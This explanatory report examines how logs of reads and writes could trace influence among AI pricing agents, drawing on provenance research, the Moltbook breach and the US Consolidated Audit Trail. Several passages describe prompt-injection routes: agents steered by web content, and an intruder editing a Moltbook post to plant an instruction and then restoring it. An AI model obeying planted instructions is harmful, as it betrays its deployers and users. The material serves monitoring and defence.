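Suppose that a marketplace does record every request as it arrives. Three kettle sellers, A, B and C, each run a pricing agent, and one day the marketplace's log contains these entries:

| Time | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | A | Sets its price to $36 (w1) |
| 12:05 | B | Looks up A's listing and receives w1 |
| 12:06 | B | Sets its price to $35 (w2) |
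| 12:10 | C | Looks up B's listing and receives w2 |
| 12:11 | C | Sets its price to $34 (w3) |
| 12:15 | A | Looks up C's listing and receives w3 |
| 12:16 | A | Sets its price to $33 (w4) |

An investigator who had only the four price changes would know little beyond their order. Any earlier change might have influenced any later one, which gives six pairs. One pair, w1 and w4, involves only A's own agent. The other five are possible indirect interactions: w1 could have directly influenced w2 or w3, w2 could have influenced w3 or w4, and w3 could have influenced w4.

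The lookups rule out two of the five pairs. C's agent never looked at A's listing, so w1 didn't influence w3 directly. A's agent never looked at B's listing, so w2 didn't influence w4 directly. Three pairs remain: w1 and w2, w2 and w3, and w3 and w4.

A's first price could still have affected C's, but only through B, whose agent saw w1 before setting the price that C's agent saw. A's agent may then have cut its price to $33 in response to a fall that its own $36 had started. A's log doesn't show this, because the only rival price in it is C's $34.

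The benefit of recording reads grows with the size of the market. In the earlier example of 10,000 pricing agents, the 240,000 price changes a day form about 28.8 billion pairs. If an investigator links each change only to the prices its agent looked up in the hour before, at most 576 million links remain, which is a fiftieth of the pairs but still 2,400 for every price change.

### Linking a write to the read that returned it

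In database theory, this link is a *write-read dependency*. Jepsen, a project that tests databases for errors, explains the term in a guide adapted from the work of the computer scientist Atul Adya. Each change to an item creates a new version, and an operation that reads a version depends on the operation that created it.

B's lookup at 12:05 therefore depends on w1. To get from the lookup to w2, an investigator needs another relation, the *process dependency*, which joins two operations that the same process carried out in order. Here the process is B's agent. The path from A to C runs from w1 to B's lookup, then to w2, C's lookup and w3, with write-read dependencies linking one agent to the next and process dependencies linking each agent's own operations.

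The log needs to include the version each lookup returned, because the time alone can mislead. Large sites keep several copies of their data, and some lag behind. If B's lookup at 12:05 had reached a copy that still listed A at $40, an investigator relying on the time would link the lookup to w1, whose price B's agent hadn't seen.

Searches are harder to record, because an agent can learn from what is missing. Jepsen gives the example of a student who looks at every library book about kiwis just after a professor has borrowed one. The student's search result depends on the loan, even though the student never sees the borrowed book. B's agent might search for kettles under $40 just after A has raised its price to $42. A's listing would be missing from the results, so the agent might see less competition and raise B's price. A log of the listings returned would contain no link to A's price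 rise. To trace that link, the operator would also have to keep the search terms and be able to reconstruct what every listing contained at that moment.

### Why a link doesn't prove influence

A write-read link shows that information reached an agent before it acted and so could have influenced the action, but not that the agent used the information. B's seller might have scheduled a $35 promotion a week earlier, or its agent might have learned of A's price from an advertisement.

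*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes what happened, what influenced an outcome and what evidence supports it. If content flowed from a source to a claim but nobody has recorded whether it supports the claim, the survey calls the connection a "candidate" link, meaning only a possible contribution. It adds that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting anything. The empty contact list in the AI Village had the same effect.

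In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) tested how misleading a path from a source to an action can be. They built 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Outside content, such as a web page, was meant to influence the agent's later action in only half of the scenarios. One method they tested, FIDES (from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025), treats a path from source to action as strong evidence of influence.

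FIDES raised false alarms in 106 of the 200 scenarios without influence and missed the influence in 92 of the 200 scenarios that had it. All the false alarms came from 14 of the frameworks, in about three-quarters of their scenarios without influence. Some over-reporting is deliberate, since FIDES is meant to block risky actions as they happen. Its designers accept that labelling an agent's output with the origin of everything the agent has read may be "overly conservative".

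Cai and colleagues' own method, NeuroTaint, raised 16 false alarms and missed 13 cases. It works from the agent's full log, including the agent's reasoning and use of stored memories. It first compares the wording and meaning of the source with those of the action. If it finds no match, it replaces the source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have acted the same way. Most of the false alarms involved actions that only shared a topic with the source, or that the agent's model could have produced from its general knowledge.

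These scenarios were security attacks, and the error rates for pricing agents could be quite different. Pricing agents usually check a rival's price in order to respond to it. But if agents A and B both cut their prices because the same supplier offered them a discount, a lookup between the two changes is weak evidence that one cut caused the other.

The marketplace can't run NeuroTaint's test because it doesn't have the agent's other inputs, but it can look for repetition. If B's price is exactly a dollar below A's on 40 occasions, that is probably not chance, though both agents could be following a third seller.

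### When everything seems to depend on everything

An agent that reads and writes a great deal creates a further problem, which security researchers call *dependency explosion*. They encountered it in *system provenance*, which reconstructs attacks from records of how programs, files and network connections affected one another. *HADES* (2024) explains that investigators who want to miss nothing treat each input to a long-running program as a cause of every later output. Most of the resulting links are false.

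*SPARSE* (Ying, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested backward tracing on more than 150 million log entries that included 15 attacks. Tracing back from one suspicious event produced about 227,589 links on average. The paper's system marks data from unfamiliar network addresses as suspicious, follows the mark as programs read and write files, and then scores whole paths by their likely effect on the event. It reduced the links to about 113 in 1.6 seconds, but 99 of those were irrelevant to the attack. In a survey cited in *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025), managers of security products said they would ideally like about 10 to 100 links in total.

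A marketplace would lack such a useful filter. Treating outside data as suspicious works on a company's computers because most of their activity is internal and routine, but to a pricing agent, every rival's price is outside data. If every agent looks up 200 listings before changing a price, each change has up to 40,000 paths leading to it from two steps back and 8 million from three. Sellers of the same product mostly watch one another, so many of these paths would run through the same few hundred listings, and every price would appear to depend on every other.

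Searching so many links is feasible, but deciding which results matter is much harder. *NovaFabric* (2026), which presents a system for keeping replayable records of agents' work, reports 30 searches, each five steps deep, in an artificial graph of 100 million links. Nearly all finished within 0.17 seconds.

Investigators can reduce the number of links by dividing an agent's activity into shorter units, such as login sessions, and connecting an action only to what the agent read in the same unit. A marketplace could do this, or ask agents to attach a task number to each request. But agents carry information between sessions. In one of Cai and colleagues' scenarios, an agent saves a confidential forecast in its memory and uses it in a report three days later. Records divided by session would not link the two events.

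### Reads that never reach the operator

In the kettle example, two pairs were excluded because the log contained no lookup. Excluding them is safe only if every read passes through the marketplace. Suppose C's seller buys price data from a firm that downloaded A's listing at 12:08. Then w1 could have influenced w3 directly, but the marketplace's log contains only the data firm's download. An investigator would wrongly exclude the pair, and might repeat the error for a hundred other sellers that rely on the same download.

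Caching has a similar effect. Many websites pay other companies to store copies of their pages and deliver them to visitors, so some requests never reach the websites' own servers.

Once an agent has saved a copy of the marketplace's catalogue, any price in it could also affect a decision days later. The operator's log can't show when the agent consulted its copy, or whether it did. NeuroTaint stores a label of origin alongside saved data, and it missed only two of 30 cases in which information passed between sessions or agents. But it runs on the deployer's side, where the saved copy is.

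The marketplace could require its bulk buyers to keep the version numbers attached to prices and to log who receives the prices, though these logs would reveal what each business was watching. Without such records, an operator log is better for identifying possible influence than for ruling it out.

### Clocks, identifiers and protection against alteration

Version numbers put the changes to one listing in order without any clock, but ordering changes to different listings requires clocks that agree. Suppose B's clock runs two minutes slow, so B's log dates its 12:06 price change to 12:04. The marketplace's log records B looking up A's price at 12:05. An investigator who combined these entries would wrongly conclude that B's agent hadn't yet seen w1 when it acted.

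Agent identifiers are just as important, because an investigator can establish a process dependency only by knowing that the same agent made the lookup and the price change. Similarly, the US stock market's audit trail can link the stages of an order only if firms report matching identifiers. Investigators also need to know who operates each agent. If one company runs both B and C, two sellers that seem to be reacting to each other independently are following one company's pricing plan.

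The record also has to withstand tampering. *vCause* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that 72% of security analysts have encountered tampering with logs, and warns that a cloud company storing the logs may also alter them or quietly discard some to save space. Existing methods let an investigator check whether a particular entry is genuine, but not whether the answer to a query is complete, which matters to a regulator who asks for everything that could have led to w3.

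In vCause, the machines that produce the log compute a hash for each version of an item. The hash separately covers the paths into and out of that version. The machines then sign a summary of the whole record and send it with the log to the cloud company. If the company left w1 out of the history of w3, the links it supplied would not match the hash. This protection added less than 1% to the monitored machines' computing work and 3.36% to the cloud's.

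vCause assumes that the machines producing the log are honest and that only the company storing it might cheat. A marketplace does both jobs, so vCause would have the same weaknesses there as the append-only ledger described earlier. Few agent systems have anything similar. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident traces in the work they surveyed.

### Moltbook as a test case

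Moltbook, the social site for AI agents, had neither reliable identifiers nor protection against alteration when it became popular in January 2026. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the security firm found a key to the site's database in code that every visitor's browser downloaded. Such a key is normally harmless because access rules limit what its holder can do. Moltbook had not set those rules, so anyone could read and change the entire database, including login tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. The researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the flaw independently, and 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that outsiders could post as any agent.

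Wiz contacted the site's maintainer on the evening of 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last gap about three hours later. Moltbook's first repairs stopped outsiders from reading sensitive tables, but they could still edit posts, which Wiz confirmed by rewriting one.

Wiz reports that Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents "were associated with roughly 17,000 human accounts", an average of 88 agents per account, but it did not trace every agent to a person. Moltbook set no limit on registrations, so anyone could create agents in bulk with a simple script. *MoltGraph* (2026), a study of activity on the site, found 2,328 agents linked to the founder's X account but no more than four linked to any other. That is difficult to reconcile with an average of 88, unless many registered agents had no listed owner or the two counts cover different agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo,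 Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted only about 185,000 active agents.

Even a complete operator log would have been weak evidence while Moltbook's database was open. Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent, so an entry would show which token was used but not who used it. An edit made with the public key would be logged under a key that every visitor had. If Moltbook had kept the log in the same database, intruders could have rewritten the log too. Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who found the flaw, told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether a post was written by an agent or by a person posing as one.

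The edits also show why a record needs to keep past versions. An intruder could have added an instruction to a popular post, waited for agents to read it and then restored the original text, leaving the post looking harmless. To find the agents at risk, an investigator would need every version of the post and a list of the agents that loaded each one.

Timing can recover some of the missing information. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses the regularity of posting to separate agents that run on their own from those that people prompt. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's token before restarting on 3 February, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. This affected the two groups differently, as the method would predict. By this measure, the posts that attracted worldwide attention, such as claims of consciousness, came overwhelmingly from agents with strong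 signs of human prompting. The method can't identify the people who prompted them.

Researchers who study Moltbook from outside have no record of what agents read, so they infer influence from the order of comments. *MoltGraph* reports that in one community, comments by each of three agents were followed by another agent's comment on the same post 97.32% of the time, after average waits of between 26 and 146 minutes. It concludes that one agent's text can steer what others do. But a later comment may respond to the original post or to somebody else. All three agents had the same rate, which suggests that it may reflect how busy the discussions were. A log of which agents had loaded each comment before replying would let researchers exclude some of these apparent reactions.

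Meta acquired Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026), so a much larger company now decides what the site records.

### Which log answers which question

An investigator can answer some questions from the operator log alone and others from a deployer log alone, but some require both:

| Question | Log needed | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
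| In what order did the accounts change their prices? | Operator | Reliable clocks or a single numbering of changes |
| Could A's price have reached C through B? | Operator | Identified reads, with the version each one returned |
| What else did C's agent know when it acted? | Deployer | Full storage of inputs, including saved copies and purchased data |
| Did C's seller tell its agent to follow rivals? | Deployer | Instructions that the seller hasn't altered |
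| Did B's price change C's decision? | Both | Proof of what C's agent read, and a test of what it would have done otherwise |
| Did a deployer leave a lookup out of its log? | Both | Matching identifiers and version numbers |

In the kettle example, the marketplace's log shows that A's $36 price could have affected C's price through B. If B's log contained an instruction to stay a dollar below the cheapest rival, it would be very likely that A's price (w1) led to B's (w2). But if C's log showed that its seller had fixed the $34 price a week earlier, A's price would have had no effect on C's.

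## The US stock market's audit trail: design, cost and control

The kettle marketplace has one operator, so one company's log can cover every seller. By contrast, US share and option trading is spread across 29 exchanges, about 40 private trading systems and hundreds of brokers that fill customers' orders from their own holdings. FINRA (2026), the industry body that oversees US brokers, gave these figures in a June letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. A program that places an order on one exchange can make programs on the others react within a fraction of a second.

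The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database of orders from nearly all of these places. Most of the programs that submit these orders are conventional trading algorithms without language models, but they affect one another through shared state, as the kettle sellers' agents do.

### From paper forms to one database

For several decades, US regulators requested information about trades by sending brokers paper questionnaires, nicknamed blue sheets for their colour. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), a public consultation on reforming the system, describes how the SEC and the exchanges moved the blue sheets to an electronic format when trading volumes rose dramatically in the late 1980s. That format is still in use. A regulator asks a broker about particular trades, and the broker sends back details such as the price, the amount and the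 customer's name. The response covers only completed trades, so cancelled orders don't appear.

Operators built continuous records later, when legal settlements required them to. Under a 1996 settlement, FINRA's predecessor created the Order Audit Trail System (OATS) for shares listed on Nasdaq. Under another in 2000, a group of options exchanges built a separate trail for options. OATS eventually covered all exchange-listed shares, but it collected orders only from FINRA's members, not directly from the exchanges. To follow an order further, FINRA had to make an agreement with each exchange, collect its data, check it and convert it to a common format.

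This process resembles the proposal to let each party keep its own log and join the logs after an incident. The SEC describes the process as cumbersome, slow and prone to error. Investigators can join two records only if they share a field, such as an order number, and some of these records shared no field precise enough to match them.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. To explain the fall, investigators needed to rebuild the order books, which show every standing offer to buy or sell at each trading venue from moment to moment. A price can drop sharply when traders withdraw their offers to buy, even if few people are selling, and a list of completed trades doesn't show those withdrawals. According to FINRA, the SEC concluded that the existing data did not allow an accurate or comprehensive reconstruction. The SEC proposed a single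 audit trail on 26 May, twenty days after the crash, according to the timeline in its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*.

In July 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to design the database together and run it themselves. The SEC approved their plan in November 2016, and in 2020 it allowed brokers to start reporting in five phases. FINRA retired OATS in September 2021. In July 2024 the operators told the SEC that the CAT was complete, 14 years after the crash that prompted it.

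### How separate reports become the history of one order

Exchanges and brokers must each send an entry when they receive or create an order, pass it to another firm, change it, cancel it or execute it. The entries go to a central processor, FINRA CAT, a subsidiary of FINRA.

Suppose a pension fund asks Broker 1 to buy 1,000 shares. Broker 1 passes the order to Broker 2, which sends it to an exchange. The exchange finds sellers for 600 shares, and the fund then cancels the rest. Leaving out the brokers' own reports of the cancellation, the processor would receive seven entries, shown here with simplified order numbers:

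| Time | Reported by | Event | Order numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Broker 1 | Receives the fund's order for 1,000 shares | A1 |
| 10:00:01 | Broker 1 | Sends the order to Broker 2 | A1, R7 |
| 10:00:01 | Broker 2 | Receives the order | R7, B4 |
| 10:00:02 | Broker 2 | Sends the order to the exchange | B4, R9 |
| 10:00:02 | Exchange | Receives the order | R9, X3 |
| 10:00:03 | Exchange | Executes 600 shares | X3 |
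| 10:00:40 | Exchange | Cancels 400 shares | X3 |

Each entry shares a number with the next, though no number appears in every row. The processor follows these overlaps, in what the plan calls a "daisy chain approach", and gives all seven entries a single CAT order number. This resembles the call chains that software engineers build, except that the common label doesn't have to travel with the order. Each firm only has to share a number with the firm next to it, and the processor adds the label afterwards.

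Because two firms report every handoff, a missing report can be detected. If Broker 2 failed to report receiving R7, Broker 1's entry would have no match. The processor sends errors back to the firms for correction and delivers the final linked record at 8 a.m. on the fifth day after the trade.

A second kind of label connects orders from the same customer. The CAT gives each customer a coded identifier that is the same at every broker, so a regulator can gather one customer's activity across all of them. The database no longer contains customers' names, so a regulator who needs a name has to ask the broker.

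Comparing entries from different firms also requires synchronized clocks. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC's latest proposal would require most clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, and clocks used only for manual orders and allocation reports to stay within one second. Firms would check their clocks before the market opened and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years.

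Two clocks that both meet the 50-millisecond limit can differ by 100 milliseconds. Trading programs can react faster than that, so reports from two brokers won't always show which broker acted first. For kettle agents that check prices every five minutes, the same accuracy would be more than enough.

### Orders that never become trades

The CAT's main advantage over the blue sheets is that it includes orders that traders change or cancel. This matters for detecting *spoofing*, for example, in which a trader gives others a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders with no intention of trading. In *layering*, a related scheme, the trader places the false orders at several prices.

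For example, a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares when the best offer to buy is $20.00. The trader places orders to buy 50,000 shares at or just below that price. Other programs read the order book, take these orders as a sign of strong demand and raise their offers to $20.05. The trader sells the 1,000 shares at the higher price, earning an extra $50, and cancels the orders for 50,000.

A blue sheet would show an ordinary sale of 1,000 shares. The CAT would also contain the large buy orders, the time of the sale and the cancellations that followed. If the trader had placed the buy orders through one broker and sold through another, neither broker would have seen the whole scheme, but the coded customer identifier would link the buy orders to the sale.

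One such episode proves little, because honest traders often cancel orders. A regulator would look for repeated instances of the same sequence, and might then ask for the trader's messages or the instructions in the trader's program. The trader holds that evidence of intent, just as the seller in the kettle case holds the instructions it gave its pricing agent.

Spoofing is an indirect interaction. The spoofer writes false orders to the order book, and they work only because other programs read the book and respond. The CAT records only what happens to orders. It has no entry for a read, so it doesn't show which traders saw a quote.

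Regulators get a copy of the public market feed, which carries the best available quotes and the latest trades. They can use it to establish what price the feed displayed at a given moment, but not which programs used that price. Some traders also take more detailed feeds that exchanges offer separately. The CAT's original design required the processor to link the public feed to the orders, but the SEC has since lifted that requirement.

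The single order number therefore follows one customer's order from firm to firm, but it does not connect the spoofer's false order to the higher offer that another program made in response. An investigator has to infer that connection from the sequence and timing of events, much as they would if they had the kettle sellers' four price changes but no record of the lookups between them.

The missing reads matter little in a spoofing case, which depends on what the spoofer did and intended. The regulator doesn't have to identify every program that reacted to the false orders. The missing reads are a bigger problem after a crash, when investigators want to know which programs set off which others, or in a case of suspected collusion, when they want to know whether rivals were responding to each other.

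Recording reads on an exchange might not help much anyway, since every subscriber receives the same feed. On an online marketplace, agents request particular listings, so a record of their requests would be more informative. The CAT's design is good evidence that a record of writes alone can be worth keeping, but very weak evidence about whether a marketplace should record reads as well.

### What regulators have done with the record

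FINRA, which oversees more than 3,200 firms, says it uses the CAT to look for spoofing, layering, insider trading and *front running*, in which a broker trades ahead of a customer's order to profit from it. It also uses the data to look for manipulation that spans shares and options, and to check whether brokers got their customers the best available terms. The data help it decide which firms to examine and what to examine them for, and it now has to ask those firms for less information.

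FINRA says the CAT has "undoubtedly strengthened" the detection of fraud and manipulation, but its letter cites no specific case or number of investigations. FINRA also has a stake in the system, because its subsidiary runs it and FINRA wants compensation for what it and the exchanges have spent building it, including loans they have not yet recovered.

The SEC reports that investigators use the CAT's records of orders and cancellations to pursue spoofing and layering, and that no other source follows individual orders across markets. It also cites reconstructing market events as a purpose. But in its April 2026 consultation, nearly two years after the system was complete, the SEC invited comments on the CAT's regulatory purpose and announced a review of how effective the data sources were and how regulators used them.

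Critics have focused on data security, governance and cost. The American Securities Association, a trade group, has led the industry's opposition to the data collection. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, quotes its president calling the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". SIFMA, a trade association for brokers and other financial firms, complains of "insular decision making and significant cost overruns" in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. Neither group disputes in these statements that the record can help catch a spoofer.

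The argument for the CAT is therefore strong in principle, because nobody can find a pattern of cancelled orders in a list of completed trades. It is much less clear how many cases the CAT has made possible. Anyone who sets up a similar record for AI agents could avoid this uncertainty by counting from the start how often investigators use it and how often another source would have given them the same answer.

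### Why it cost more than planned

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the central database would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The operators' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, over four times as much.

The main reason was the amount of data. The 2016 plan expected about 58 billion records on each trading day, or 14.6 trillion a year. In 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, more than ten times that number. Options were a large part of the growth in market activity. SEC staff calculated that options quotes on a median day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

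The system became cheaper per event as it grew. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) gives the operators' figures for events and for cloud fees, which are what they pay to store and process the data on rented computers. The last column divides one by the other:

| Year | Events | Cloud fees | Fees per million events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 109 trillion | $136 million | $1.25 |
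| 2023 | 116 trillion | $128 million | $1.10 |
| 2024 | 154 trillion | $135 million | $0.88 |

These rates give a rough idea of what a smaller record might cost. At 88 cents per million entries, recording a year of price changes in the earlier example of a marketplace with 10,000 pricing agents would cost about $77. Recording every price the agents looked up would cost about $185,000, and recording one line per check would cost about $925.

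A marketplace would probably pay a higher rate, since the CAT's operators get discounts. The figures also leave out staff and identity verification. For the CAT, they leave out the fees of the company that runs it, $54 million in the final 2025 budget, and everything brokers spend on preparing their reports. Even so, the figures support the claim that an operator can record writes cheaply and suggest that a single large marketplace could afford to store reads too.

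The operators have since cut the CAT's 2025 budget from about $249 million to $228 million in May, then to $188 million in November. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, still nearly three times the 2016 estimate.

Much of the saving came from processing the data less. In December 2024 the SEC agreed that the processor no longer had to link quotes from options market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell options. The CAT still receives these quotes and runs basic checks on them, but doesn't assemble them into histories. The same decision allowed cheaper storage for working files older than 15 days. The operators expected to save about $20 million in the first year and later raised that estimate to about $30 million.

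On 27 March 2026, the SEC approved a larger package of seven changes, estimated to save $55 million to $73 million a year. Some made the temporary exemptions it granted in September 2025 permanent, so the savings may partly overlap with cuts already in the 2026 budget.

One change ended the routine provisional version of each order's history, which the processor had produced by 9 p.m. on the day after the trade. The processor now produces it only when the SEC asks, and regulators otherwise wait until the fifth day for the final version. An exchange's investigator who notices suspicious cancellations can still look at the separate entries, but has to wait longer for the CAT to link them. The delay matters little in a spoofing case that will take months, but it matters more in the days after a crash.

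The other changes concern data storage, data availability, reference data, late reports, rejected messages and an online search tool. The SEC acknowledged that such measures can make the record less useful or raise brokers' costs, but judged that the package struck a reasonable balance.

The operators had first drawn up a plan that would have saved $70 million to $90 million. They withheld it after brokers' representatives objected that parts of it would raise brokers' compliance costs. A change that saves the record-keeper money can shift work to those who report to it, so the central budget doesn't include the full cost of a record.

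The operators also asked for comments on abolishing the coded customer identifier. This would save more money, but it would remove the easiest way to connect the two halves of a spoofing scheme that runs through two brokers. The storage savings seem a better model for a marketplace, which could keep plain entries for every price change and postpone the expensive work of linking them until somebody has a reason to investigate.

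### Who pays and who decides

Cost was hard to control partly because the SEC set the requirements, while the exchanges and FINRA ran the system. The exchanges and FINRA own it through a joint company where each member has one vote. FINRA counted 28 members in June 2026, and major decisions needed 19 votes. Exchanges with the same parent company vote together in practice, and four corporate groups held 21 of the votes, so as few as two groups could block a major decision. FINRA had only one vote, though it oversees the off-exchange trading that makes up more than 40% of US share volume.

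The SEC had no vote, but it was a main user of the data, its rule determined much of the design, and the operators needed its approval to change the plan. FINRA argues that the SEC should bear the consequences of its choices. If the SEC had to pay for faster linking, it would have more reason to consider whether the speed was necessary.

The same arrangement made it difficult to agree on how to fund the audit trail. FINRA notes that the operators filed their first funding proposal eleven years ago and still have no permanent model. In 2023 they proposed charging by the number of shares traded. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association challenged the SEC's approval in court. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order that had put the model into effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding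 Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025), the court put its decision on hold so that the SEC could do an economic analysis.

The SEC approved a revised fee model on 16 March 2026. PRIA's *SEC Approves New Fee Model for Stock Trade Audit Trail* (2026), a summary from a service that tracks regulations, explains that the fee for each party to a transaction still depends on the number of shares traded. Eight days after the approval, the American Securities Association and others went back to the Eleventh Circuit. The operators set new fees for brokers to cover costs from 1 May.

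Charging by shares traded is simple, but the CAT's expenses rise with the number of messages it stores and processes. A program that places and cancels a million orders without trading adds at least two million entries but owes nothing. A marketplace that paid for its log through a commission on sales would have the same problem, because an agent could check prices repeatedly without selling anything. A charge per request would match the cost better, but it would also discourage honest sellers from checking prices.

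On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to end the joint arrangement. It would replace Rule 613 with Rule 17a-26, under which exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the SEC or to an organisation it chose. Congress would fund this through the SEC's budget. *Federal Register Watch* (2026), from Bureaucracy Times, a blog that follows federal agencies, summarises the SEC's reasoning that disputes over cost and priorities were hard to resolve because each exchange had one vote and the SEC had none.

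The plan has unusually broad support. Legis1 lists FINRA, Citadel and the exchange companies Nasdaq, Cboe and MEMX among those that had already backed funding through Congress. SIFMA (2026) endorsed the proposal, and the American Securities Association welcomed it. These supporters have a reason to prefer a system in which they no longer pay for the CAT directly, but taxpayers wouldn't necessarily pay instead. The SEC already offsets its budget with fees on share sales, known as Section 31 fees. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation argues in its *Comment Letter in Response to the SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release* that the change would add congressional oversight at no extra cost to taxpayers.

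The savings from the new structure are uncertain. Randall mentions more than $100 million a year, but the 2026 budget is only about $156 million, so Randall's figure probably includes cuts that the SEC and the operators have already made. Moving the CAT into one agency should make it clearer who is responsible for its cost, but it doesn't reduce the number of events to store.

Public control would bring its own risks. Congress could give the SEC too little money to maintain the database, and the exchanges would depend on the SEC for data they need for their own supervision. Nasdaq and Cboe have asked for equal access. The SEC may also lack the staff. Roland (2026) reported in August, in *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*, that the agency would assess whether it had the resources to take over. The SEC could hire FINRA CAT to continue the work, as SIFMA has suggested.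 The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and the SEC has given no date for a final rule. Separate lawsuits challenge its authority to require the CAT at all.

### What a record of AI agents could copy

The CAT combines the two kinds of record contrasted earlier. Exchanges are operators, and they report what happens on their systems. Brokers report what they did with their customers' orders, so their reports are closer to a deployer log, though they contain none of a trader's reasoning. Each set of reports fills gaps in the other, and the central processor can join them because they share order numbers. This is good evidence that competing companies can produce records that can be linked, even in enormous quantities.

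The brokers' half of the audit trail would be harder to reproduce for AI agents. A broker needs a licence to do business, and the SEC or FINRA can penalise it for failing to report. Nobody needs a licence to run a pricing agent, so a system for agents would have to rely more on the operator's half. Even in the stock market, only regulated firms have to report, and FINRA notes that the CAT would not capture trading outside them.

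An audit trail for AI agents would also need a different kind of identifier. The CAT's code identifies the customer, so ten agents run by one seller would share it, and investigators couldn't tell which agent had done what.

Another advantage of the stock market is that orders have a standard form. Every order names a security, a quantity and usually a price, and only a few things can happen to it. A kettle listing is nearly as simple, so a marketplace could record price changes in much the same way. Posts on a site such as Moltbook, or edits to a shared document, don't fit this pattern because their influence depends on the wording. Two agents could plant the same instruction in different words, so the record would have to include the full text.

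Not every shared environment needs a trail that spans several operators. The stock market does because the same share trades in many places at once. Much of the CAT's difficulty, including the voting blocs and the lawsuits over fees, came from making dozens of operators and their customers share one system. If two kettle sellers compete only on one marketplace, that marketplace can keep the log and decide how to pay for it on its own.

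Where sellers compete on several marketplaces, it would be cheaper for each operator to keep its own log and hand over the relevant part when a regulator asks. The experience with OATS is a warning against doing this without preparation. Operators would first have to agree on common identifiers for sellers, agents and products, and on how closely their clocks must match, because investigators may not be able to add these to old records.

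## Other market-wide records: tagged trading algorithms and fuel prices

Each trading venue in the EU keeps its own record of orders and gives it to regulators on request. The EU has no central database of orders like the CAT. The venues' records identify trading algorithms as well as customers. India's exchanges also label algorithms, using labels they issue themselves. Germany collects petrol stations' prices in a central register that anyone can consult.

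| | EU trading venues | Indian stock exchanges | German fuel register |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the record covers | Every order, change and cancellation | Retail investors' algorithmic orders | Every price change at a station |
| Who labels the program | The firm that uses it | The exchange | Nobody |
| Who can see the record | Regulators, on request | Exchanges and the regulator | The public |

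US futures regulators considered going further and inspecting the traders' own code, but gave up the idea in 2020.

### Europe: records on both sides, joined on request

Article 25 of MiFIR, the EU's main regulation on trading in financial instruments, requires both operators and participants to keep records. Under the text published by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, investment firms must keep data on all their orders and transactions for five years. Trading venues must keep data on every order advertised through their systems for at least five years.

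The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 24.6.2016* (2016), known as RTS 24, requires a trading venue to record which member firm submitted each order and which client the firm was acting for. The venue must also record which person or algorithm within the firm made the investment decision, and which person or algorithm was responsible for executing the order.

Suppose a bank's program 17 decides to buy 10,000 shares and passes the job to program 42, which splits it into 100 small orders to avoid pushing up the price. The record of each order names the bank and both programs. If program 42 repeatedly places large orders and cancels them, a regulator can see that one program was responsible and ask the bank how that program works.

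The venue also numbers each event to show which of two events with the same timestamp came first. It takes nearly all its times from the clocks of the system that matches buyers with sellers, so the discrepancies between firms' clocks that affect the CAT don't arise within a single venue. The venue also records each order's priority in the queue, so that a regulator can rebuild the order book.

The algorithm codes cover only programs inside the member firm. If a hedge fund's program sends orders through a broker, the venue's record identifies the fund but has no code for the program. Firms also choose the codes themselves, so two banks running the same software would probably give it different codes.

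An order also doesn't keep one number from venue to venue. A venue's order code has to be unique only for one order book, one financial instrument and one day. To trace a client across venues, investigators have to request each venue's records and match the client's identifier. The EU thus doesn't have to link every order in advance, but its regulators have more work to do when they investigate.

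A 2024 revision of MiFIR would make this easier. It requires venues to keep the data in a machine-readable format with a common template, and lets regulators request data continuously. But these changes take effect only when a new version of RTS 24 does. ESMA's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting under Art. 26* (2025) proposed no new version, because ESMA wanted to reduce the burden on firms and review all the reporting rules together, so the 2016 standard remains in force. That review led to ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026), which recommends a single framework in which firms would report each transaction only once.

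A regulation from the European Commission (2025) extends the venue's duty to crypto-asset trading platforms, which must also keep records of all orders.

### India: labels that the exchange issues

India's rules cover ordinary investors who trade through software, often bought from a specialist company. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from SEBI, the country's markets regulator, makes the exchange responsible for identifying each program.

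The company that sells the software must first join the exchange's approved list. The investor's broker then asks the exchange for permission to offer the algorithm, and the exchange supplies an identifier that every order from the algorithm must carry. SEBI says the purpose is to create an audit trail. Brokers may let software connect only with a key specific to the software company and the client, and from a fixed internet address. An order can therefore be traced to both the program and the investor.

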